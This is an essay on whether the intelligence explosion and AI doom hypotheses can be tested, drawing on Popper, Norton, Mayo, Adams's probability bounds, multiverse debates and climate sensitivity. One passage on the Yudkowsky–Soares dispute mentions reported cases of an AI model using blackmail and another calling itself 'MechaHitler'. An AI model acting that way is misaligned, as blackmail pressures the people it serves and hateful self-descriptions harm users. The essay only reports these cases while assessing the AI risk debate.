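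Dubhashi and Lappin's article *AI Dangers*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2017, is better than the argument Häggström attributes to them. They do write that most or all of the case for existential risk "seems to rest on mere logical possibility", but they don't use the swan argument, and they give reasons for thinking superintelligence is remote. Moore's law concerns hardware and will run into physical limits. The recent successes of deep learning had come in narrow tasks, mostly with large amounts of labelled data, and none of the systems worked in a loop of self-improvement. On copying brains, they note that scientists had essentially mapped the connections in a nematode worm's tiny nervous system by 2006 and still had little understanding of how it worked. Dubhashi and Lappin concluded that the probability of runaway machine intelligence was "exceedingly small", at least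 in the foreseeable future.

These are ordinary inductive arguments for something like H1, so Häggström's charge of vulgopopperianism, which he made about the seminar and a later Facebook exchange, doesn't apply to the article. Some of the reasons are now out of date, since AI systems are no longer confined to narrow tasks and do a good deal of AI research. Even at the time, the reasoning had a gap. Dubhashi and Lappin wrote that it was difficult to compute a meaningful estimate of the probability, and that AI was too immature for credible risk assessment, unlike climate change or gene editing. If they couldn't estimate the probability, they had little basis for calling it exceedingly small. Their objections to the case for superintelligence are reasons to doubt H2, but confidence in H1 needs its own support.

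A defender of the two could reply that the burden of proof does fall on whoever claims that something exists. Nobody can search the whole universe to show that there are no dragons, whereas someone who believes in dragons only has to produce one. Karlsson similarly puts the burden on those who propose an idea. This is a sensible rule of thumb, because people can invent any number of things that might exist, and nearly all of them don't.

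The rule fits H2 poorly, though. By Häggström's account, all three men agreed that some arrangements of matter would be far more intelligent than a human being, but they disagreed about how hard it would be for people to find one. That is a question about a quantity, and such questions have no natural default answer. If two hikers disagree about whether the next village is more than two hours away, neither should be presumed right, and both need evidence, such as a map.

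Sceptics can also meet a burden of proof. In the Facebook exchange, Dubhashi compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying that a black hole would appear at the CERN particle physics laboratory and destroy the world. Häggström replied that Giddings and Mangano had published strong arguments that the CERN disaster was unlikely, and that nobody had done the same for AI. But Häggström was also asked for his own evidence, which was a fair request whoever has the burden of proof.

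### Support instead of falsifiability

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, argues in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* (2025) that falsifiability has never separated the two and never will. He distinguishes good science by its strong inductive support, meaning that the evidence gives good reason to believe its claims. Support comes in degrees, so there is no sharp line between science and pseudoscience.

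Norton argues in part that bad theories pass Popper's test too easily. In the nineteenth century, Samuel Rowbotham and Alex Gleason championed a flat, disc-shaped earth with the North Pole at its centre. On such a disc, lines of longitude keep spreading apart as one travels south, so the southern tips of Africa and South America must be much further apart than on a globe. Sailors could check this, so the theory was falsifiable. Newton's physics is also falsifiable and, strictly speaking, false. For Norton, the difference is that the available evidence supported Newton's theory when he proposed it, while the flat earth contradicted centuries of astronomy and surveying.

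Dowsers, who claim to find underground water by walking over it with a stick, also make testable predictions. The US Geological Survey warned the public in 1917 that dowsing was thoroughly discredited, but the German research ministry still paid for a test of 500 dowsers in 1986. Norton counts dowsing as repeatedly falsified. Its supporters have always found excuses, and the physicist William Barrett suggested in 1911 that dowsers were clairvoyant.

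Norton also objects that the criterion excludes good science. Modern cosmology relies on the cosmological principle, the assumption that the universe is roughly uniform on a large enough scale. Astronomers keep finding irregularities at the largest scales they can probe. If space is infinite, a defender can always answer that the scale wasn't large enough, so no observation can refute the principle. Few people would call cosmology a pseudoscience for that reason.

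A Popperian can answer some of these objections. The cosmological principle, like the claim that element 72 exists, belongs to a larger theory that people can test. Popper also required scientists to take refutations seriously, not just to make falsifiable statements. Mayo reads him as holding that many unscientific theories, including astrology, are falsifiable, and that people become unscientific by clinging to a theory after it has failed. That would answer the objection about dowsers. But Popper also wrote that a statement belongs to empirical science if and only if it is falsifiable, and the flat earth is a good counterexample to that criterion taken alone.

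One of the older objections that Norton revives matters more for forecasts. Popper rejected induction. He called a theory that survives a test "corroborated", which describes how it has done so far and gives no reason to expect it to do well in future. The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that this leaves nobody with rational grounds for relying on any prediction. People who ask about an intelligence explosion want to know what to expect, and a strict Popperian could give them no reason to rely on a theory's predictions, even if the theory had passed every test so far.

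Norton's approach also removes the odd result in the table. Following the logician Carl Hempel, he complains that "all electrons are spin one half" counts as science by Popper's criterion, while "there exists an electron that is not spin one half" does not. If we ask instead how well the evidence supports each sentence, evidence for one is evidence against the other, and both belong to the same inquiry. The same is true of "an explosion will happen some day" and "no explosion will ever happen."

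If Norton is right, people who expect an intelligence explosion gain almost nothing by adding a date. "An intelligence explosion will begin on 3 March 2041" is falsifiable, but nobody has any reason to believe it. Norton still treats unfalsifiability as a possible symptom of other problems. The claim may be beyond the reach of any evidence, like a claim about parallel universes that never affect ours, or its supporters may be avoiding evidence they don't like. The undated explosion claim is within reach of evidence, because measurements of the returns to AI research bear on it. Predicted dates that keep moving back are a better reason to suspect that supporters are avoiding evidence.

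The drawback of Norton's view is that it offers no quick way to judge a hypothesis. In the comments in 2013, Sumpter described a similar view, a spectrum of hypotheses with more or less data behind them. He and Häggström could both have agreed with Norton's article and still disagreed with each other.

### Should anyone draw the line at all?

In 1983 the philosopher Larry Laudan published "The Demise of the Demarcation Problem", in which he attacked attempts to separate science from pseudoscience. Mayo, who disagrees with him, says philosophers have since tended to avoid general statements on the subject. But she agrees that what really matters is whether a hypothesis is warranted, and she admits that falsifiability as usually understood is both too weak and too strong a requirement. It would count any crazy theory already shown to be false as scientific, but exclude the most impressive theories,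 because they don't strictly contradict any observation without further assumptions.

Mayo still thinks part of Popper's idea is worth saving, if we apply it to inquiries instead of theories or whole fields. An inquiry is scientific if the people conducting it seriously tried to find out where they might be wrong. If a method would have produced agreement with a favoured theory whatever the facts were, the agreement is bad evidence. Mayo found a clear statement of this rule in the report on Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who invented his data. The investigators wrote that researchers must design a study so that facts against their hypothesis have at least as good a chance of emerging as facts in its favour.

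Mayo has a practical reason for keeping some criterion for what is scientific. Committees that investigate misconduct have to decide what counts as bad science, and people's careers depend on the decision, so philosophers can hardly dismiss the question as meaningless.

Her version is probably the most useful for the intelligence explosion, because under it two people can study the same hypothesis, one scientifically and one not. Tadepalli's inquiry put the hypothesis at some risk, since the estimate of the efficiency return could have come out clearly below the threshold. Someone who takes every new AI system as a sign that the explosion is near, and every slow year as a lull before it, behaves like the Marxists Popper knew, who found confirmation on every page of the newspaper.

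### The charge today

Recent versions of the complaint are mostly about the claim that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. That claim differs from the intelligence explosion hypothesis, since an explosion might end well and a disaster might happen without one, but critics often attack the two together and the logic is similar.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's argument in numbered premises. One is that claims without testable hypotheses, predictive models or falsifiability are religious speculation. Another is that the arguments for existential risk from AI are unfalsifiable. The paper marks this second premise as implicit, although it is the one that most needs an argument. Andreessen also holds that the arguments for existential risk are contradictory, because they describe an AI that can destroy the world yet goes wrong through a bug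 or blind obedience to a rule. If he were right, logic alone would refute them, without any test.

Three founders of the AI company Mechanize give a fuller version of this argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They are responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The book argues that AIs trained by anything like current methods will end up with alien preferences, and will kill everyone in pursuit of them once they are powerful enough. The three critics object that the book relies on parables and an analogy with evolution instead of evidence from existing AI models. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a superintelligence as proof, but argue that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable", and that the book's method is closer to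 theology than to science.

The word "functionally" matters because the book's title is falsifiable by Popper's definition, since people could build a superintelligence and survive. It is in the same position as the comet of 2120, except that running the test could be fatal. Barnett and colleagues want an indirect test that people can carry out beforehand. They write that predictions about superintelligence are credible only if they follow from a theory with evidential support, which is Norton's criterion rather than Popper's. This is a reasonable request, and they could have made it without mentioning falsifiability.

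The critics also argue that the evidence counts against the book. They say that if its theory were right, people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that as of November 2025 this had rarely or never happened. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed cases of bad behaviour in an online appendix, including an AI model that used blackmail and another that called itself "MechaHitler". The critics answer that these behaviours look human, not alien. But if observations can count against the theory, it is testable after all.

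Norton describes the same inconsistency in the dispute over creationism. In 1999 the US National Academy of Sciences said that nobody could meaningfully test creation science. But in 2008 it answered a creationist challenge by describing how evolution could have produced the eye and the bacterial flagellum, which treated at least some creationist claims as testable.

The critics' best answer is that Yudkowsky and Soares always find a way to fit new evidence to their theory. Barnett and colleagues write that the two may be reinterpreting their old claims, or the claims may always have been vague, and that the result is the same. Popper would have separated these cases, because he thought Freud's theory had never been testable, whereas Marx's was testable and had failed. Readers can fix vagueness by asking for a more precise claim, but a habit of reinterpreting claims is a reason to distrust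 the people who have it.

Yudkowsky has made at least one falsifiable prediction. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The prediction was wrong, which counts against him as a forecaster. Shariatmadari adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right, which is true but isn't a reason to believe his predictions.

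Yudkowsky replied to earlier charges of this kind that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, anyone can predict that the best chess program will beat an amateur, even though nobody can predict its moves. A commenter on a repost of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum added that some dangers may not appear until AI systems are very capable, so the arguments for them have to be logical rather than empirical. The commenter maintained that a chain of reasoning is still a legitimate way to learn something.

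Both replies are correct but limited. A lack of symptoms today is weak evidence against a theory that predicts late symptoms, but it is not evidence for the theory either. People trust the chess prediction because the program has already won many games. A chain of reasoning also needs premises that somebody has checked.

The intelligence explosion hypothesis is easier to test than the extinction claim because researchers can already measure parts of the loop. If they found that the gains from extra research were clearly too small to sustain the loop, the case for expecting an explosion would be much weaker long before 2100.

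## How much support does a conclusion inherit from tested premises?

Measurements of parts of the loop bear on the larger question only if support for the parts carries over to the whole. Häggström's defence of C1 also depends on this. Nobody is certain of all the premises of such an argument, so we need to know how much support a validly deduced conclusion has when each premise is only probable.

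### Adding up the doubts

The philosopher Ernest Adams studied this question. Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, define the uncertainty U of a statement as the probability that it is false. For example, a statement with a probability of 0.9 has an uncertainty of 0.1. The uncertainty of a validly deduced conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises:

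U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + U(premise 2) + … + U(premise n)

Patrick Suppes proved this first, in 1966, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013). The proof is short:

1. If the argument is valid, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false.
2. So the conclusion is no more likely to be false than "at least one premise is false" is to be true.
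3. The probability that at least one premise is false is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. It equals the sum if no two premises can be false together, and is smaller if they can.

Here is what the rule gives for three arguments with five premises each.

| Probabilities of the premises | Sum of the uncertainties | Guaranteed minimum for the conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five at 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
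| Five at 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Four at 0.95, one at 0.3 | 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 | 0.1 |

When an argument has several doubtful premises, its conclusion can be less probable than any of them. If five premises each have a probability of 0.9, the conclusion is guaranteed a probability of only 0.5. In the third argument, most of the doubt comes from one premise. If researchers made the other four certain, the guaranteed probability would rise only from 0.1 to 0.3, so they would do better to work on the weak one.

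The conclusion can be as improbable as the rule allows. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. Together, the 1,000 statements that a particular ticket will lose entail that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. Their uncertainties of 0.001 each add up to 1, so the rule allows the conclusion to have a probability of 0.

The conclusion is usually more probable than this, because it may be true for other reasons. If we deduce that a bakery closes on Sundays from the premise that every shop on its street does, and the florist turns out to open, the premise is false but the bakery may still close. Premises can also be false in the same cases, which leaves more cases in which they are all true. If five premises are independent and each has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all five are true is about 0.59, so the conclusion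 is at least that probable.

The figures in the last column are therefore lower bounds on the conclusion's probability, not estimates of it. If the premises guarantee a probability of only 0.1, this argument alone gives little reason to believe the conclusion, but it doesn't follow that the conclusion is probably false.

Adams also found a tighter limit on a conclusion's uncertainty, which shows that an argument is much safer if a doubtful step has a backup. This example adapts one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in letters. I can travel if my passport is valid and either the bus or the train is running. The uncertainties are 1/11 for the passport and 2/11 each for the bus and the train. A fourth premise, about the weather, has an uncertainty of 4/11 but doesn't affect whether I can travel. The uncertainties add up to 9/11, or 5/11 without the weather. Adams's refined rule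 counts the bus and the train at half weight, because I can still travel if only one of them fails, and this lowers the limit to 3/11.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can instead make a conclusion look too unlikely. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal recalls that the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination in 2015. Silver had assumed six stages, each with a 50% chance of survival, and 0.5 to the sixth power is just under 2%. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later accepted that his reasoning had been wrong. titotal thinks Silver probably erred by treating the stages as independent, when a candidate who survives the early stages has shown strengths that help in the later ones.

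An argument's conclusion can be true even if some of its premises are false, whereas Trump had to pass every stage. Multiplying the premises' probabilities can therefore understate the conclusion's probability, even without Silver's mistake.

### Evidence that supports a theory but not its consequences

Adams's rule takes the probabilities of the premises as given. People arguing about the intelligence explosion more often say that some evidence "supports" a premise or a theory, which can mean either that the evidence raises its probability or that the evidence makes it probable. Philosophers call the first "relevance" and the second "firmness", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013). A positive test for a very rare disease supports the diagnosis in the first sense but may not in the second, because the patient may still be unlikely to have the disease.

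Hempel proposed in the 1940s that evidence which supports a hypothesis also supports everything the hypothesis entails. This is the special consequence condition. It sounds like common sense, and it is correct for firmness, because a hypothesis can never be more probable than something it entails. It fails for relevance, as we can see with a pack of 52 cards:

- Before anyone looks at a card drawn at random, the probability that it is the ace of spades is 1/52. The probability that it is an ace is 4/52, or 1/13.
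- Someone looks at it and says truthfully that it is black. That leaves 26 cards, two of which are aces.
- The probability of the ace of spades is now 1/26, twice what it was. The probability of an ace is 2/26, which is still 1/13.

Evidence can support a statement without supporting everything that statement entails. For example, "it is the ace of spades" entails "it is an ace", but learning that the card is black supports only the first, because colour bears on the card's suit and not on its rank. *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* uses a counterexample of this kind that goes back to Rudolf Carnap in 1950.

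Evidence can even support a theory while counting against one of its consequences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we learn that a company's revenues rose in 2019, but we don't know which industry it belongs to. This is some evidence that revenues rose throughout the industry, which would mean they rose at any given competitor. But the company may have taken customers from its competitors, so the same news can make it less likely that a particular competitor's revenues rose.

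The problem is most obvious when a theory combines two unrelated claims. One such theory is that water boils at 100°C at sea level and that an intelligence explosion will happen by 2100. Anyone who boils water at the beach and measures its temperature has tested this theory. A reading of 100°C supports it, since a different reading would have refuted it. The theory entails that an intelligence explosion will happen by 2100, but the reading is no evidence for that.

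A more plausible theory can have the same fault. It might combine a good account of how computers improved in the past with a claim about what machines will do once they design their own successors. Each success of the historical account would support the combined theory, but it would support the claim about the future only if something connected that claim to the historical account.

Häggström was right that data such as Moore's law inform theories of an intelligence explosion, but data can support a theory that predicts an explosion without making an explosion any more likely. To support the prediction, the data must either make the whole theory probable or support the part of it that produces the explosion.

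### When the argument itself may be wrong

So far we have assumed that the argument is valid and that we know how probable its premises are. Both assumptions can fail. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the fact that experts who calculate the probability of an event are really giving its probability if their argument is sound. The overall probability of an event X is

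P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where A means that the argument is sound, and P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. Suppose an argument gives X a probability of 0.9, we think there is a 0.5 chance that the argument is sound, and we would give X a probability of 0.1 if it were not. Then

P(X) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5

So the argument's 0.9 becomes 0.5 once we allow for the chance that the argument is bad.

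The figure of 0.1 has to come from what we know about X apart from the argument. If we had no idea what it should be, P(X) could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95. Two people can therefore agree on how good an argument for an intelligence explosion is and still disagree about the odds, because they differ on how likely an explosion would be apart from that argument.

Ranges like this are common when people reason from uncertain premises. In *Degradation in Probability Logic*, Wallmann and Kleiter discuss Gilio's result that adding premises to certain kinds of argument widens the range for the conclusion. An elaborate argument can therefore be less informative than a simple one, even if every added premise is reasonable.

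Ord and colleagues wrote mainly about disasters with tiny estimated probabilities. Suppose a safety report gives the chance of a catastrophe as one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The same reasoning lowers extremely high probabilities.

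*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, draws a rule of thumb from this. If we are only 99% sure that an argument is sound, it can lower our probability for a claim by at most a factor of 100, however small a probability the argument gives that claim.

A small chance of error matters much less when the estimated probability is moderate. Ord and colleagues note that it might change an estimate from 10% to 10.001%. Most forecasts of an intelligence explosion are not one-in-a-billion claims, so a small chance of an arithmetic mistake matters little. The formula is still relevant to these forecasts because the chance that the whole argument is unsound may be large.

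An argument of this kind can go wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction of lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

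A longer argument is more likely to contain an error. One safety analysis for a particle collider on Long Island needed about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had only a one in ten thousand chance of error, the analysis would have about a 0.3% chance of containing a flaw. This is Adams's sum with 30 uncertainties of 0.0001 each.

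A second argument for a conclusion adds support if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If two independent arguments each have a one in ten chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is one in a hundred. The physicists Giddings and Mangano used this approach to argue that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN would not be dangerous. They first argued that any tiny black hole it produced would quickly evaporate. In case that was wrong, they argued that a black hole that didn't evaporate would probably also keep its electric charge, which would make it easier to use evidence about cosmic rays to rule out a danger. In case that was wrong too, they argued that dangerous black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. A second argument for an intelligence explosion would not add support in this way if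 it shared an assumption with the first, for example that research compute will stay plentiful.

### Inside and outside the tested range

The nitric acid case does well on all these standards. Its premises concern ordinary substances, ordinary bodies and a period of half an hour, and people have plenty of experience with all three. The conclusion also has a backup, like the journey with a bus and a train. A newborn held under plain water for half an hour would die too, so the conclusion would hold even if we were wrong about the acid.

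A premise becomes much less secure when used outside its tested range. It then combines the claim that a pattern has held wherever anybody has looked with the claim that it will continue to hold further out. Tests may have made the first claim almost certain, but the deduction needs the second. In the table above, the argument with one premise at 0.3 could be an example, with four well-tested premises and one extrapolation.

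The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that we can't tell from observations alone whether a pattern will continue. His example used an invented colour word, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with ravens. Call a thing "blite" if it is black and examined before some future date, say 2061, or white and first examined after that. Every black raven seen so far fits "all ravens are blite" just as well as "all ravens are black", but the first hypothesis predicts that ravens first examined after 2061 will be white, and the second predicts that they will be black.

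Nobody expects ravens to change colour when the comet comes back, but we can't rule out such changes just because they look contrived, since some occur in nature. Water is liquid at 1°C and solid at −1°C. Someone who had only seen water in a warm country might reasonably but wrongly conclude that it is always liquid or vapour.

Even the best theories have limits of this kind. Newton's mechanics works very well for bridges and planets but gives wrong answers for the electrons in an atom. Ord and colleagues therefore ask whether a theory is "adequate", meaning precise enough for a given purpose, rather than whether it is correct. A false theory can be adequate, as Newton's is for building a bridge, and a theory that passes every test in one area can still be useless in another.

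Even a large amount of data may give little support to a conclusion far outside its range. titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over about 50 years, in which the number of deaths per attack followed a simple statistical curve. Extending the curve to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause human extinction in the next 50 years. But the data cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths per attack, and the extension covers seven more. A slight downward bend in the curve would make the estimate at least a thousand times smaller. The slope also varied a good deal over the study period.

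Karlsson raised the same objection in the comments on *No nonsense* in 2013. He wrote that world population and human lifespans had also grown impressively, but that nobody could extend those trends indefinitely, because food runs short and people get cancer. He asked why computing and intelligence should be different. Häggström replied that all serious thinkers on the subject accept that exponential growth must eventually flatten. He said it was an open problem whether it would flatten before or after machines became far more intelligent than people.

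I think Häggström was right about this. But if nobody knows whether the ceiling comes too early, nobody can give a high probability to the premise that it comes late enough, so a deduction that uses this premise can't guarantee much. Karlsson still needed more than the existence of a ceiling to show that an explosion won't happen.

An extrapolation is safer when people understand why the pattern holds and what would break it. A runner's times at distances from 500 metres to a marathon are a good guide to their time over 30 kilometres, but a poor guide to their time over 500 kilometres. We know enough about food, sleep and injuries to at least explain why the longer race is different. Without such understanding, it helps to extend the range a little at a time and check whether the pattern still holds at each stage.

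Sometimes an argument fails because of a premise that nobody wrote down. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the way heat moves through rock to estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old. Ord and colleagues explain that he had left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody knew about at the time. His calculation assumed that there was no unknown source of heat, and Adams's sum can't include doubts about an assumption that nobody has noticed.

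People can agree on the form of an argument and still disagree about how likely its premises are. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 estimates of the probability of various catastrophes. Two of them concerned a pandemic caused by laboratory research on influenza. Both used the same simple model, in which someone catches the virus in the laboratory and safety measures then fail, but their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

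### The same dispute in physics

Physicists have had a similar argument about the multiverse, the idea that our universe is one of a great many. Many of them take the idea seriously, although perhaps nobody can ever observe the other universes. Max Tegmark defended it in *The Mathematical Universe* (2007) in much the same way as Häggström later defended C1. Tegmark argued that parallel universes are a prediction of certain theories rather than a theory themselves, and that a theory needs only one testable prediction to be falsifiable.

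Tegmark drew a comparison with black holes. General relativity predicts what happens inside a black hole, and although nobody outside can check, physicists take the prediction seriously because the theory has been right about so many things they can check. *Testing the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics with Cosmology* (2014) makes a similar defence and adds that nobody should take the simplified version of Popper too seriously.

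The cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk disagreed in *Defend the integrity of physics* (2014). They objected that the multiverse explanation relies on string theory, which nobody has verified, and on speculative mechanisms for producing universes with different physics. They also thought the explanation too flexible. The multiverse is supposed to explain why the constants of nature happen to suit life, but if every combination of constants exists somewhere, its supporters could give the same explanation whatever astronomers observed. One version, by the physicist Leonard Susskind, would be false if space turned out to have negative curvature, but that finding would prove nothing about the other versions.

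More generally, Ellis and Silk warned that "conclusions arising logically from mathematics need not apply to the real world." This is too strong as a complaint about deduction, because whatever follows from premises that are true of the real world is also true of it. Their complaint about string theory is better, because it identifies a premise that lacks evidence. In *Physics is not in danger of abandoning empiricism*, a physicist whose doctoral research Silk had supervised also found both good points and muddled thinking in their article.

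Tegmark's defence is correct as far as falsifiability goes, but it doesn't show that the successes of a theory support its claims about other universes. The special consequence condition fails here as it did with the cards. How much support the other universes get depends on which premises they need, and Tegmark's own list makes this fairly easy to see:

- **Regions of space too far away for us to see.** These follow from inflation, the theory that the very early universe expanded extremely fast. Much of the evidence for inflation is also evidence about the kind of space that would continue beyond our view.
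- **Regions with different constants of nature.** These need inflation and also the "landscape" of possible universes from string theory. This is where the criticism by Ellis and Silk is most convincing.
- **The parallel branches of quantum mechanics.** These follow if the basic equation of quantum mechanics applies to everything without exception. Physicists have tested it extremely well on small systems, but applying it to cats and people is an extrapolation.
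- **Universes for every mathematical structure.** These need Tegmark's own hypothesis that all such structures physically exist, which has far less behind it than quantum mechanics does.

In general relativity, nothing special happens to space at the edge of a black hole, so a physicist who accepted the theory outside and rejected it inside would have to explain why it stops applying there. The comparison with black holes works best for distant regions of space, and it would be harder to defend the landscape of string theory with the same argument.

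Tegmark later accepted a further condition for testability. In *The Multiverse Hierarchy* (2009), he gave the example of a theory with 666 parallel universes, none of which contains oxygen. We can refute it because our universe contains oxygen. But a more realistic theory allows universes to differ, so it is testable only if it specifies which universes exist and how to assign probabilities across them. For some multiverse theories, nobody had worked out how to assign those probabilities.

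The intelligence explosion hypothesis has an advantage over the multiverse, because people would notice an explosion if one happened. Until then, its supporters have to defend it the way Tegmark defends the multiverse, and they face the same question about which premises the conclusion depends on. If a theory of AI progress fits the past well but predicts an explosion only because of an added assumption about machines that don't exist yet, the fit is little evidence that an explosion will happen.

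### Running the argument backwards

Adams's rule also constrains sceptics. If someone accepts that an argument for an intelligence explosion is valid but gives its conclusion a probability of only 1%, the probabilities they assign to each premise being false must add up to at least 0.99. With five premises, they must think at least one has about a 20% chance or more of being false. They can't consistently find every premise nearly certain and dismiss the conclusion as absurd. Sceptics should therefore be able to say which premises they doubt, so that other people can look for evidence about them.

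Deduction helps a hypothesis that nobody can test directly mainly by connecting it to claims that people can test, and Häggström was right that this brings the hypothesis within reach of science. But deduction can't supply support that the premises lack. If an argument has five testable premises and each is as likely to be false as true, their uncertainties add up to 2.5, and the argument guarantees no minimum probability for the conclusion. People would have to test the premises under conditions close to the ones in which the argument uses them.

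## Is climate modelling a fair comparison?

Häggström's defence of C1 relies on a comparison with C2, the climate projection for 2100. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how scientists estimate the warming from carbon dioxide, how much of that reasoning is deduction, and how accurate their earlier projections were.

### From carbon dioxide to degrees

The Earth gains heat from sunlight and loses it as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide absorbs some of the outgoing radiation, so if its concentration rises, the Earth at first loses less heat than it gains. Climate scientists call the size of this imbalance the radiative forcing and measure it in watts per square metre. The IPCC's *Working Group I* report of 2001 gives a simple formula for it:

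ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀)

C₀ is the starting concentration, C is the new one, and ln is the natural logarithm. For a doubling, ln 2 is about 0.693, so the forcing is 5.35 × 0.693, or about 3.7 watts per square metre. Because of the logarithm, each further doubling adds the same amount.

Scientists obtained the constant 5.35 by calculating how radiation passes through the atmosphere, not by fitting it to past warming. The estimates have moved a little as the calculations improved. According to the same IPCC report, earlier assessments used 4.37 watts for a doubling, and newer studies gave between 3.5 and 4.1. Etminan, Myhre and colleagues (2016), in *Radiative forcing of carbon dioxide, methane, and nitrous oxide*, found that the older formulas gave results about 9% too low at high concentrations. The current IPCC figure is 3.93, give or take 0.47, from Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021),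 *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*. This figure also includes some quick adjustments in the air, clouds and plants.

The next step is to calculate the warming that would restore the balance if nothing else changed. A warmer body gives off more radiation, and Forster and colleagues put the extra loss at 3.22 watts per square metre for each degree. Dividing 3.93 by 3.22 gives about 1.2°C. This step is close to pure physics, since a rough calculation from the law of thermal radiation and the Earth's average temperature gives a similar loss of 3.3 watts per square metre for each degree.

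But warming changes other things too. Warm air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas. Melting snow and ice uncover darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Clouds, which both reflect sunlight and trap heat, also change. The table adds these feedbacks one at a time, using the values that Forster and colleagues give. A positive number means the feedback adds to the warming. The last column divides 3.93 by the net heat loss per degree with the feedbacks added so far.

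| Effect | Watts per square metre, per degree | Very likely range | Warming from a doubling so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A warmer Earth radiates more | −3.22 | −3.4 to −3.0 | 1.2°C |
| Water vapour, and how temperature varies with height | +1.30 | +1.1 to +1.5 | 2.0°C |
| Less snow and ice | +0.35 | +0.10 to +0.60 | 2.5°C |
| Clouds | +0.42 | −0.10 to +0.94 | 3.4°C |
| Vegetation and atmospheric chemistry | −0.01 | −0.27 to +0.25 | 3.4°C |

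The equilibrium climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2. Forster and colleagues' best estimate is 3°C, slightly below the figure at the bottom of the table because they also use other evidence. Their likely range is 2.5 to 4°C and their very likely range is 2 to 5°C. Clouds account for most of the uncertainty. If only the cloud feedback changes, the same division gives 2.3°C at the low end of the feedback's range and 6.1°C at the high end.

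A projection for 2100 also has to allow for the oceans, which warm slowly and delay the full effect. If carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, the warming by the time it has doubled is likely to be between 1.4 and 2.2°C, with a best estimate of 1.8°C. If the concentration triples by 2100, which is about 1.6 doublings, the projected warming is roughly 1.8 × 1.6, or about 2.9°C, with a likely range of 2.2 to 3.5°C. Full climate models calculate the warming year by year and include other gases and the cooling effect of airborne particles. C2 starts from emissions rather than concentrations, so it also needs an estimate of how much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air.

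### Where the deduction stops

A climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes much larger than a single cloud. It can't calculate each cloud from the laws of physics, so modellers use a parameterisation, a simplified rule for how much cloud a box contains under given conditions. They adjust the numbers in this rule to make the model behave like the real atmosphere. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020) that, because of this tuning, a model's match with past temperatures isn't always an independent test of it.

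C2 is therefore only partly a deduction. Once the modellers have fixed every number, the temperature in 2100 follows deductively. But they get some of the numbers by induction from the observed climate, and must assume that the same values will work in a warmer one. The water vapour step needs less of this extrapolation. The effect of water vapour alone is 1.85 watts per degree in satellite observations and 1.77 in models, a difference well within the uncertainty of either figure.

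The latest generation of climate models shows how awkward tuning can be. Many older models had too little liquid water in the cold clouds over the Southern Ocean. As their simulated world warmed, too much ice turned into droplets, which reflect more sunlight, so the models underestimated the warming. Modellers used satellite data to correct the clouds in some newer models. According to Forster and colleagues, such changes help explain why some newer models have a higher climate sensitivity, and some of the high-sensitivity models fit recent warming and ancient climates less well. Improving one premise can therefore make a model's conclusion worse, perhaps because the old error had been cancelling another.

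The IPCC no longer relies on these models alone. One of its other estimates of climate sensitivity uses the historical record and needs hardly any cloud physics:

1. Between 1850–1900 and 2006–2019, the forcing rose by 2.20 watts per square metre.
2. The Earth was still taking up 0.59 watts more than before, mostly into the oceans. So the warming up to then had offset the other 1.61 watts.
3. That warming was 1.03°C.
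4. At the same rate, offsetting the 3.93 watts from a doubling takes 3.93 × 1.03 / 1.61, or about 2.5°C.

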